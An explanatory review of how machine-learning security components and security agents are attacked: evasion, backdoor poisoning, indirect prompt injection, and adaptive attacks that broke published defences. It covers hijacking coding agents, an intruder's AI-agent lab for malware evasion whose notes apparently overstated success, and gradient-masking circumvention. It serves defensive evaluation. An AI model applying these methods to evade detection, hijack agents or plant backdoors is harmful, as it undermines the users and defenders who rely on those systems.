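# Input sanitisation, uncertainty quantification and counterfactual testing as defences for AI security systems under attack

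## What are AI security components, and how are they attacked?

Security teams use machine learning because they have far more files, network connections and emails to check than people can get through. A *security component* is an AI model or agent whose job is to detect, analyse or block malicious activity. Unlike most other machine learning systems, security components get much of their input from the attackers they are meant to stop, who can keep rewriting it until something evades detection.

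Researchers have proposed keeping these components reliable under attack by cleaning their inputs before use, measuring the uncertainty of their outputs, or testing whether an output changes when one part of the input changes. How well these defences work depends on how the components produce those outputs and on what the attacker can see and control.

### The main kinds of component

A *malware classifier* estimates whether a file is malicious. Software usually first turns the file into *features*, a list of numbers and yes-or-no facts such as the file's size, the system functions it calls and the text strings it contains. A model trained on labelled examples then turns the features into a score.

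A *network intrusion detector* does similar work on traffic or system logs. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) distinguished two strategies that are still in use. Anomaly detection flags anything unusual for a given user or machine, while policy detection looks for behaviour defined in advance as undesirable.

*Phishing filters* score emails and web pages for signs that they impersonate someone trustworthy, and can use the wording, the addresses or the look of the page. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a commercial detector that combines several models, each analysing a different aspect of the page's image. When the detector is uncertain, it passes the page to a human analyst.

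A newer component, the *prompt-injection detector*, guards another AI system. It reads text before a language model receives it and scores how likely the text is to contain planted instructions.

Language-model agents call software tools, read the results and decide what to do next. Some sort incoming alerts by urgency, and others analyse suspicious programs. Microsoft announced one of the latter, Project Ire, in August 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA*, it runs decompilers (tools that turn machine code into readable code) and other analysis software, then judges whether a file is malicious. Microsoft says Project Ire built a strong enough case against one piece of malware to justify automatic blocking.

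### From a score to a decision

Most of these components produce a score, which can't block an input by itself, so somebody has to choose a threshold. The component flags an input *x* whenever its score *s(x)* is at least the threshold *t*.

Moving the threshold *t* changes two rates. The *detection rate*, also called recall, is the share of malicious inputs that the component flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering *t* raises both. At the extreme, the component flags every input and both rates are 100%.

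Neither rate answers the question an analyst actually has, which is how likely it is that this alarm is real. For that one also needs the *base rate*, the share of all inputs that are malicious. Bayes' theorem combines them:

P(malicious | alarm) = P(malicious) × detection rate ÷ [P(malicious) × detection rate + P(harmless) × false-positive rate]

A classifier that detects 99% of malicious files, with a false-positive rate of 1%, can still produce mostly false alarms. If it scans 1,000,000 files, of which 1,000 are malicious, it correctly flags 990 malicious files and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 990 of the 10,980 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

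If the classifier caught all 1,000 malicious files, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would raise that share to about half.

Axelsson considered a harsher case, in which a small computer installation produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that misses nothing would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be genuine. Axelsson acknowledged that the inputs were his own estimates, but harmless events outnumber intrusions so heavily that the conclusion holds even if those estimates are considerably wrong. He also argued that if few alarms were real, the security officer would soon ignore them all, even if there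 were few enough to investigate.

The same arithmetic can help check published test results. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* gives results for a set of Windows drivers, the small programs through which the operating system controls hardware. Of the files the agent flagged, 98% were malicious (a precision of 0.98). It caught 83% of the malicious drivers (a recall of 0.83) and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a harder test on around 4,000 files that Microsoft's automated systems had failed to classify, in which precision was 0.89, recall 0.26 and the false-positive rate 4%.

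Those precision figures are possible only if a little over half of the files in each test were malicious. The table applies the same detection and false-positive rates to the million files above.

| Component | Detection rate | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier in the example | 99% | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9.0% |
| Same, but misses nothing | 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
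| Same, with a tenth of the false positives | 99% | 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 49.8% |
| Project Ire, driver test | 83% | 2% | 830 | 19,980 | 4.0% |
| Project Ire, hard files | 26% | 4% | 260 | 39,960 | 0.6% |

Assuming that one file in a thousand is malware is a little unfair to Project Ire. Files that reach this kind of agent have usually been through other filters, so malware is probably more common among them. Still, nobody can interpret a precision figure without knowing what share of the files were malware, and every defence that raises the false-positive rate even slightly adds false alarms that lower precision.

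The need to limit false alarms also helps the attacker, because it pushes defenders towards a high threshold *t*. A malicious file can then look suspicious and still get past, as long as its score is below *t*.

### Evasion, poisoning and indirect prompt injection

*Evasion* means changing a malicious input so that a trained model accepts it as harmless. The attacker starts from a malicious input *x* with *s(x)* ≥ *t* and looks for a version *x′* with *s(x′)* < *t* that still does its job. Evasion predates modern neural networks. Vassilev and colleagues recount that researchers demonstrated it against simple spam filters in 2004.

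Much of the later research used images, where changes must usually be too small for a person to notice. That rule fits security badly. Nobody checks whether a program's bytes look natural, so a malware author can add as much as he likes, provided the program still runs. But he can't change every feature freely. A mathematical attack may produce a combination of features that no working program could have, and he then has to find a real file that comes close. Researchers have done this with Android malware.

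Real attackers seem to need less ingenuity than that. Researchers reviewed 4,600 pages that the commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that someone had altered to evade it. The alterations were cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of mathematical optimisation. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020), which examined deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users, also concluded that unsophisticated attacks were more probable than optimised ones and just as hard to defend against. The phishing sample is biased because it contains only pages the detector marked as uncertain, so it excludes any evasion that the detector confidently classified as harmless.

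*Training-data poisoning* happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or modifies some of the examples from which the model learns. Researchers first found this attack in security, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms in 2006 and against spam classification in 2008. Security systems were exposed because some learn from data that attackers supply, as when a spam filter learns from incoming mail. In one variant, *backdoor poisoning*, the attacker trains the model to respond to a chosen pattern and later adds that pattern to whatever he wants the model to let through.

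In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in material that a language model reads as data, such as a file, web page or email, and the model follows them. No user has to type anything malicious.

This works because a language model receives its orders and its reading matter in the same form, as one long sequence of tokens (words and word fragments). Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, locate the weakness in *attention*, the operation by which the model relates each token to the others:

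Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q represents the kind of information relevant to each token, K the kind each token can supply, which is matched against Q, V the information it passes on, and *d* is a scaling constant. No term records who wrote a token or whether anyone should trust it. Developers can train a model to give less weight to commands that appear inside documents, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them, and an attacker can search for wording that still works. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning compare the problem to cross-site scripting, a long-standing web vulnerability in which a browser runs an attacker's text as if it were part of the page's own code.

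Injection can also do more damage than evasion, which gets one bad file past a classifier. A successful injection can make an agent report that the file is safe, hand over passwords or run commands, because an attacker who controls the agent's instructions can use its tools.

### What the attacker can see

An attack is easier for someone who knows the component well. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by how much they know. A *white-box* attacker has the model, its parameters and its training data, and can calculate which change to a file would lower the score fastest. A *black-box* attacker can do little more than submit inputs and see the outputs. A *gray-box* attacker is somewhere in between, and might know which features a malware classifier uses but have no copy of the model.

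The difficulty of a black-box attack depends largely on what the component returns. If it returns scores, the attacker can make a small change to the input, keep it if the score falls, and try another. If it returns only the decision, most changes have no visible effect, so the attacker has to search along the boundary between "blocked" and "allowed", which is harder but still quite feasible. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a software-security foundation, gives a higher estimate of thousands of queries without knowledge of the model, and roughly a tenth as many with full knowledge. Both are rules of thumb, and the number varies with the model and with how freely the attacker can alter the input.

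Two standard precautions are therefore to hide the scores and to limit how often anyone can query the component. In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries would take about a week if limited to one query a minute. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers rarely succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every part of a system, so limiting attempts gives some protection.

Rate limiting is a poor fit for security components, however. OWASP lists security monitoring that must analyse all traffic as an exception, since a detector that stops checking after too many inputs would miss any attack that follows. Attackers can also avoid rate limits with a *transfer attack*, in which they train or obtain a similar model, refine their input on it, and send only the finished version to the target. Researchers used such a substitute model to evade the email protection of the security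 company Proofpoint.

Prompt injection often needs even less probing of the target model. OWASP points out that attackers can reuse ready-made inputs that work against many models, and a limit on queries cannot stop an attack that succeeds on the first try.

### Security agents turned against their users

The Cybersecurity AI framework is an open-source set of agents that scan computer systems for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Security professionals use it to test networks, so its agents constantly read material from machines that might be hostile. Mayoral-Vilches, a developer of the framework, and Rynning tested whether a server could take over the agent examining it. The *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal, was 91.4% (128 of 140 attempts across 14 variants of the attack). Successful takeovers took about 20 seconds on average.

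With a new set of guardrails, none of 140 attempts succeeded. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the authors already knew the 14 variants when they built the guardrails and report no *adaptive attack*, meaning one designed against the defence being tested. An earlier set of guardrails in the same framework had failed, and the authors acknowledge that the new ones are fragile. They conclude that today's language-model security agents are "fundamentally unsafe for deployment in adversarial environments without comprehensive defensive measures".

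In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published a brief called *Friendly Fire*. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf attacked two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, while the agents were checking someone else's code for security problems, a task their makers advertise. The researchers got their own code to run on the user's machine. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* adds that both agents were in a mode that lets them approve their own commands, and that the tests covered Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 as well as GPT-5.5. These were recent models in an out-of-the-box configuration.

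The AI Now Institute concludes that agents of this sort are unfit for safety-critical and national-security work, and that no change to the model can repair the flaw. A demonstration like this shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed. The claim that the flaw is permanent rests on an argument about how language models work. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning make the same argument, but conclude that such agents are acceptable with enough protection around them. So the disagreement is about whether protection outside the model can be good enough.

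The institute doubts that making a person approve each command would help much against *Friendly Fire*, because people who face repeated requests under time pressure stop reading them. Axelsson raised the same concern about alarms in 1999, and it counts against any defence whose last step is to ask a human.

### Where the three defences act

An AI security system goes through several steps, often using several models, before it blocks a file. Software parses the input, a model scores it or an agent reads it, and a threshold or a written verdict leads to an action. Errors in one step carry over into later ones. Evtimov and colleagues observed that models in deployed systems often act on the output of other models, so if one model lets an invalid input through, the models after it must process data they weren't designed for.

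In *input sanitisation*, a *sanitiser* removes, rewrites or normalises parts of the input before it reaches the model. This requires working out what can be removed without destroying the evidence that the component needs. *Uncertainty quantification* takes place between the model's output and the action. It estimates how sure the component is, so that doubtful cases can go to a person or a slower check. *Counterfactual testing* runs the component again on an input that differs in one chosen respect, to find out what caused its decision. This can happen before deployment or just before an action takes effect.

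## What would show that a defence works against an attacker who adapts?

Developers who propose a defence often report an attack success rate close to zero. Many of them measure it with *static attacks*, which are designed before the defence exists or chosen without regard to it. A low rate then shows that the defence stops known attacks. But a malware author whose file gets blocked will change it, so the more important measure is how often he gets through after that.

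### Why known attacks are a weak test

A fixed collection of attacks is a sample of what worked on earlier systems. Developers often use the same or a similar collection to build the defence, by training a model on the attacks or tuning a filter until it catches them. In most of machine learning, the test results would still be somewhat informative because future inputs tend to resemble past ones, but an attacker chooses inputs that don't. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated attacker for language-model agents, makes the same objection to fixed test sets and adds that adaptive tests have repeatedly shown their results to be wrong.

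A little notation makes the difference exact. Suppose a test has *n* cases, such as *n* malicious files, and let S(i, a) be 1 if attack *a* succeeds on case *i* and 0 if it fails. With one prepared attack aᵢ for each case,

static success rate = (1/n) × Σᵢ S(i, aᵢ)

An attacker who can choose from a whole set *A* of possible attacks needs only one that works:

adaptive success rate = (1/n) × Σᵢ max S(i, a), with the maximum taken over all *a* in *A*

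Suppose three attacks are tried on ten files. The first works on files 1 to 4, the second on files 4 to 7, and the third on files 7 to 10. Each succeeds on 40% of the files, but together they get every file through. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, suggests running many attacks and counting the best one for each image. Even this gives only a lower limit on the true adaptive rate, since nobody can try everything in *A*.

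The same paper defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is final, by an attacker who uses full knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the *threat model* (the stated assumptions about what the attacker can do). If the developers then patch the defence, they need to test it against a new adaptive attack.

"Adaptive" has two meanings. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on making agents resistant to prompt injection, machine-learning researchers use the word for an attacker who knows the defence, while security researchers use it for one who keeps refining his attack by trying it on the target. The paper calls these attackers *defence-adaptive* and *iterative-adaptive*. A tester can be either without being the other, so readers need to check what a claim of "adaptive evaluation" means.

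It is reasonable to assume that the attacker knows the defence. This assumption comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even when the enemy knows how it works. An army can replace a leaked key much faster than a leaked design. Similar reasoning applies to security components, because anyone can buy a commercial product or download an open-source guardrail. Defenders also rarely find out what a particular attacker knows, so they cannot tell how long a defence that depends on a secret design will keep working.

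Secrecy can still make an attack harder, as hiding scores does. That benefit is best measured separately, by testing the same defence against attackers who know different amounts about it.

### Earlier lessons from image classifiers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods of detecting doctored images. They considered an attacker who didn't know there was a detector, a white-box attacker who knew everything about it, and a gray-box attacker who knew how it was trained but had no copy of it.

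One of the ten methods trained a classifier of handwritten digits to put doctored images in a separate class. It caught 98.5% of the doctored images made without knowledge of the defence. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained classifier directly, they succeeded every time, and had to alter the images only about 10% more than before the retraining. Keeping the trained model secret hardly helped, since a transfer attack still succeeded 98% of the time.

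None of the ten methods withstood an attacker with full knowledge, though a couple made the attack noticeably harder. In one case Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the images, and testers who stopped there would have judged the detector effective. Carlini and Wagner worked out why their search had stalled, changed the quantity it minimised, and reached 98% success.

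By 2020 nearly every newly published defence for image classifiers came with some adaptive evaluation, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. The developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers and needed only well-known tools, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. They claim only that the developers hadn't tested their defences well enough to know whether the underlying techniques have value.

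### Twelve defences for language models

Testing got worse again when researchers turned to language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most developers tested their defences only with lists of published attacks, or with a generic attack given little computing power. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. Some guard against prompt injection and others against *jailbreaks*, in which users themselves try to get output that the model's developer has forbidden.

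All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes an input, scores how close it came to the goal, selects the most promising attempts and uses them to improve the next proposal. Nasr and colleagues used four families of search, which differ mainly in where the proposals come from:

- Gradient methods calculate which word fragments to swap, which requires access to the model's internals.
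- In reinforcement learning, a language model writes the attacks, and training adjusts it towards whatever scored well. It had 32 sessions of five attempts on each case.
- Evolutionary search has a language model rewrite earlier attempts, keeping a varied pool of the best ones. It could make up to 800 queries.
- More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Meta SecAlign is a language model trained to ignore injected instructions. Its developers had reported a 2% success rate for the static attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents, but evolutionary search reached 96%. Text filters also performed poorly, as did MELON and Data Sentinel, two detectors that rely on hidden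 checks.

A static test can miss vulnerabilities that an adaptive attacker would find. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence added, but evolutionary search succeeded in 75% of cases, and half of those successes took 58 queries or fewer. Using only the standard attack, a developer could have tested a filter that did nothing in front of the model and truthfully reported an attack success rate of zero.

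Nasr and colleagues also compared human attackers with an automated evolutionary search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants together succeeded in all 29. This comparison favours the humans, because many people attempted each combination while the search ran only once. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

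Most human attempts in the competition failed, but the participants still beat every challenge. In one challenge, which protected GPT-5 Mini by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, only about 0.2% of submissions worked. Researchers use "attack success rate" for both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of cases that an attacker eventually breaks, and the first can be tiny while the second is close to 100%.

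The researchers wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so they gave themselves generous computing resources and chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed against it. Their figures therefore don't show what resources a real attacker would need. They also tested each defence on its original benchmark where they could, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences against each other. They left out designs in which an agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted material, because injected text can't change such a plan and the attacks would have failed in most of the scenarios. These designs restrict what an agent can do, but the study's success against twelve other defences doesn't prove that every defence will break.

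### What a larger budget buys

Models have become harder to fool since then. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks carried over from a public human competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, then tried a stronger attacker made up of sixteen AI agents working together.

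The evaluation used 100 artificial scenarios. In one, the user asks a model to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants it to record a set of vital signs in an unrelated health app. The attacker can add text to what the last booking tool returns. An attack succeeds only if the model then calls the attacker's chosen tool with almost exactly the right values. The sixteen agents worked in eight teams of two, sharing notes and rankings of their best attempts. Each agent could test 20 candidate attacks per scenario, for a total of 320 queries.

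The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted attack in 87% of scenarios when the researchers counted only the first 150 queries, and in 66% at the full budget. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 34% to 10%. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were each at 1% at the full budget.

These percentages mean little without the attacker's budget. *AutoPI* therefore reports success as a function of budget, which also shows whether the attacker was still making progress when the test stopped. The results also depend on which model attacks. Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker in the results above. When any of three weaker Gemini models replaced it, Argon as defender resisted in all 100 scenarios at 150 queries.

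Kurakin and colleagues tested models but did not test any of the three defences discussed here. For the main experiments, they switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini. They also chose harmless actions as the attacker's goals, so that a model couldn't resist just by recognising that an action was dangerous. A sanitiser or a check on the agent's actions might have stopped many of these attacks, but its developers would have to show this using an attacker who optimises against both the defence and the model.

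### What zero successes can prove

Suppose that an evaluation runs 1,000 attacks and none succeeds. If each attack independently has a true success rate *p*, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The standard way to find an upper limit, called the Clopper–Pearson interval, is to ask how large *p* could be before that result became too unlikely. For a two-sided 95% interval, "too unlikely" means a chance below 2.5%:

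(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/1000) ≈ 0.0037

The true rate could therefore still be about 0.37%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 500 independent tries succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0037)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.84

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses a one-sided limit, which replaces 2.5% with 5% and leads to the "rule of three", where the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, or 0.3% here. The paper also calculates that if a model produces harmful output 0.1% of the time, a test of 313 prompts will find none in 73% of cases.

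The table uses the two-sided limit throughout.

| Independent attacks, none successful | Upper limit on the true rate | Chance of at least one success in 500 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 84% |
| 15,000 | 0.025% | 12% |

The last row corresponds to a real result from *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested nine defence configurations against an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. The only one that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, used ordinary program code to check each response before the user saw it. Those 15,000 failed attacks are much better evidence than the 140 failed attempts against the Cybersecurity AI guardrails, for which the same formula gives an upper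 limit of 2.6%.

These limits assume that the attempts are independent and that each has the same probability *p* of success. An adaptive attacker uses each failure to choose his next attempt, so the attempts aren't independent and *p* changes as he goes along. In one of Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, the early failures would have been a poor guide to later attempts. The early attempts all scored badly, but midway through training the attacking model found a few that partly worked and rapidly refined them into one that exploited specific details of the defence.

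Kurakin and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Flash against attacking agents that began with no stored strategies. When the agents carried nothing over between scenarios, the model resisted in 35% of scenarios at 150 queries. When they could add each successful strategy to a shared database and use it in later scenarios, the model resisted in 5%.

Their headline result supports the same conclusion. If every query against Gemini 4 Argon had the same independent chance of success, resistance of 87% after 150 queries would imply resistance of 0.87^(320/150), or about 74%, after 320. The prediction would be higher if some scenarios were harder to attack than others. Actual resistance was 66%, although with only 100 scenarios, chance could explain some of the gap.

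*Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, treats a whole multi-step adaptive attack as one trial with its own fixed budget. Counted this way, 1,000 queries might amount to ten campaigns of 100 queries each. If all ten campaigns fail, the upper limit on the success rate of a campaign is 31%, compared with 0.37% when each query counts as a trial.

Even this limit, like any confidence interval, covers only campaigns by the same sort of attacker as the one tested. When the weaker Gemini models failed to break Argon in any of 100 scenarios, the formula would have given an upper limit of 3.6%. The stronger attacker broke it in 13% of scenarios with the same number of queries.

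### An intruder's own test laboratory

Real attackers test and refine their work, according to Sophos, a company that sells endpoint protection (software that monitors individual computers for malicious activity). In May 2026 Sophos found an intruder developing malware to evade its product and those of CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Its report *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes about a dozen AI agents, coordinated through a commercial coding assistant, that wrote malware, tested it on virtual machines running the products, and revised it based on the results. The agents produced nearly 80 modules covering more than 70 evasion techniques. Sophos says that they did weeks of work in days, and that the same operator later deployed ransomware and stole data.

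In *PIPETTE*'s terms this attacker was iterative-adaptive, and only the capacity of his own machines limited his query budget. A limit on queries to a central server does little against someone who runs the product locally. Such an attacker can still be detected, though. Sophos noticed this operation because an unfamiliar computer, registered under a customer's account, set off alerts for files in a test folder.

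It is less clear how well the malware worked. According to the agents' notes, nearly every module got past the products after several rounds. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, the company's first account of the case, says the recorded test output doesn't necessarily support this, and that people reviewed and directed the work. All of this comes from Sophos, which is describing attempts to beat its own product and has a commercial interest in both the threat seeming serious and the product seeming to hold up. Endpoint products also combine many kinds of detection, so the case gives no success rate against an AI classifier in particular.

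No one knows how common such laboratories are. Sophos could examine this one only because the attacker left his tools on a device it could inspect. The altered phishing pages described earlier were much cruder, and perhaps most attackers still need nothing more sophisticated. But if agents make prolonged trial and error easy, defences that hold only because attackers don't make that effort may fail.

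### What a convincing evaluation reports

An evaluation should begin by stating what the attacker knew. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, is unusually clear about this. Its attacker received a written description of the defence and, where available, a summary of what the defence had blocked, but couldn't see inside the model. The paper also gives the attacker's query budget of 200 evaluations per case, so readers can tell that an attacker with more queries or access to the model's internals might do better.

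Along with the size of the attacker's budget, developers should say whether it applies to each case or to the whole test, how often the attacker could start again, and whether he could use what he learned from one case on the next. They should also say how they judged success. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacking model sometimes earned high scores by exploiting the scoring formula, for instance by repeating a target phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defence. They therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

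An evaluation must measure false positives and attack results on the same version of the defence, at the same threshold. Otherwise a developer can report the detection rate from a strict setting alongside the low false-positive rate from a lenient one. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, so that readers can compare papers. That rate is too high for a deployed malware classifier, because malware is so rare that most alarms would be false.

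For an agent, developers also need to report utility, because an agent that refuses every task is safe from injection. *PIPETTE* measures the share of legitimate tasks that an agent completes when nobody is attacking it, and the share it completes during an attack, which is called utility under attack. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, one defence, a text filter, cut the share of tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

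*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test protocol for controls that check an agent's actions. The protocol also covers the burden these controls add, including the extra computing they need and how often they ask a person for approval. Too many requests would weaken security as well, for the reason the AI Now Institute gave.

The attacker's costs are harder to determine. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that can be broken by a day of computation on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors doesn't offer the kind of security that good ciphers do. They are right, but such a defence might still deter an attacker who had to repeat that computation for every email. It would deter him much less if he could reuse the result on a million emails, so an evaluation should also report whether an attack that works on one case works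 on others.

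## Can cleaning the input protect a classifier of files, traffic or images?

A sanitiser works when the attacker's change is in a part of the input that the classifier doesn't need. For example, the header of a Windows program still contains bytes left over from DOS that modern Windows doesn't use. An attacker can set them to whatever lowers the malware score, and a defender can set them to zero before the model reads the file. Most changes are harder to separate from the evidence the classifier needs, and an attacker who knows what the sanitiser removes will put the change somewhere else.

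### Four ways to clean an input

The simplest way to clean input is to reject anything malformed. A traffic monitor might drop a packet whose stated length doesn't match its contents. OWASP extends this to input that is valid but very unlike the training data. Neither check requires knowing what attacks look like, but unusual inputs are often harmless. Evtimov and colleagues found even basic validity checks hard to apply to machine learning, where a defender can't easily tell an attack from something new but genuine.

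Normalisation converts equivalent forms of an input into one, for example by zeroing unused header bytes or reassembling a message split across several packets. The attacker then gains nothing by choosing between those forms. But normalisation only covers equivalences the defender has thought of, and no general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing. One published attack moves pieces of a program's code to a new part of the file and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing, so the program runs as before even though its bytes are quite different.

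A third approach discards detail, for example by compressing an image as a JPEG. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), by Xu, Evans and Qi, proposed reducing the number of colour levels in an image or smoothing neighbouring pixels. The system then compares the classifier's output on the original and simplified images, and a large difference suggests an attack.

Suppose a sanitiser rounds colour values, which run from 0 to 255, to eight evenly spaced levels about 36 apart. If an attacker moves a value from 70 to 78, both round to 73 and the change disappears. If he moves one from 60 to 52, the rounded value drops from 73 to 36, which is more than four times his original change. An attacker who knows the levels can concentrate on values near a rounding boundary. Warren He and colleagues, in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), showed that an attacker who took feature squeezing into account could still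 fool the system with small changes.

The most ambitious sanitisers rebuild the input with a generative model trained to produce realistic examples. They replace the suspicious image with a similar one generated by the model, which should remove the attacker's noise if that noise is too unnatural for the model to reproduce.

Discarding detail and rebuilding the input suits images much better than files or traffic. An image only has to stay recognisable, so a sanitiser can alter every pixel. A program may crash if one byte changes, and a receiver discards a packet whose checksum no longer matches its contents. A sanitiser that delivers a cleaned file or cleaned traffic to the user can therefore make only changes known to be safe. It can avoid this limit by cleaning only the copy that the model reads and delivering the original, but then anything it removed from the copy still reaches the user,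 and the classifier has to find the evidence in what is left.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

To attack an image classifier efficiently, a white-box attacker calculates the *gradient*, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the classifier's error. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error, then repeats the process. Many sanitisers disrupt this calculation. For example, if a sanitiser rounds pixel values, most small changes have no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attack stalls and the defence looks strong, although images that would fool the classifier still exist. Researchers call this *gradient masking*.

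In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences said to resist white-box attackers, all from a leading 2018 conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers circumvented six of those completely and one partially. The other two used *adversarial training*, which means training the classifier on attacked images.

Their main technique deals with a sanitiser *g* that has no useful gradient. The attacker runs *g* normally to see what the classifier *f* receives, but when he calculates the gradient he pretends that *g* does nothing. Since a sanitised image usually looks much like the original, g(x) ≈ x, and therefore

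gradient of f(g(x)) with respect to x ≈ gradient of f, taken at the point g(x)

This is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. If the defence also adds randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Defences that run a long optimisation loop can make the gradient shrink to nothing or explode. Against those, the attacker can restrict the search to images that the loop would leave unchanged.

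Three of the seven defences tried to remove the attacker's noise from the image. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for one that used image denoising and 9% for PixelDefend, which rebuilt the image with a generative model. Defense-GAN, which also rebuilt the image, kept 55%. The researchers argue that its underlying principle gives no protection either, and that the ideal attack fell short only because the generator was flawed.

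Gradient masking is even less useful in security than these results suggest. A malware author who submits files and watches the verdicts doesn't need the gradient, so hiding it doesn't slow him down. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists black-box attacks doing better than white-box ones as a warning sign that a defence is masking gradients.

### Purifying images with a diffusion model

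A *diffusion model* generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one as a sanitiser called DiffPure. It first adds noise to the suspicious image *x*:

noisy image = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

Here ε is random noise and α is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the amount of noise increases. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

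Nie and colleagues proved that as noise increases, the distributions of clean and attacked images grow steadily more alike. Enough noise removes the attacker's small changes, but too much also removes the features that identify what the image shows. *ADBM* (2024), a later paper on purification, reports that taking 150 noise steps instead of 100 raised accuracy on attacked images from 42% to 49% but lowered accuracy on clean ones from 92% to 88%.

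In the original tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, a classifier protected by DiffPure correctly labelled 70.6% of attacked images when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255. The best comparable adversarial training method reached 65.2%. DiffPure could also protect an existing classifier without retraining it. Nie and colleagues tested an adaptive attack, but calculating the full gradient through all the denoising steps needed too much memory, so they used a mathematical shortcut called the adjoint method.

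*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned the shortcut's reliability and, using better attacks, put DiffPure's accuracy at about 47%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) calculated exact gradients and also found that DiffPure did worse than its developers had claimed.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in the later attacks too. Some used too few random draws, and in others rounding made the gradient calculation use slightly different time steps from the purification. They also objected to testing each attacked image only once. Purification is random, so the same image may be classified correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, and a spammer or phisher can often send it again.

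They therefore purified each image ten times and counted the attack as successful if any of the ten results fooled the classifier. They also tried a stronger version of the defence, which classifies the image by a vote across the ten results.

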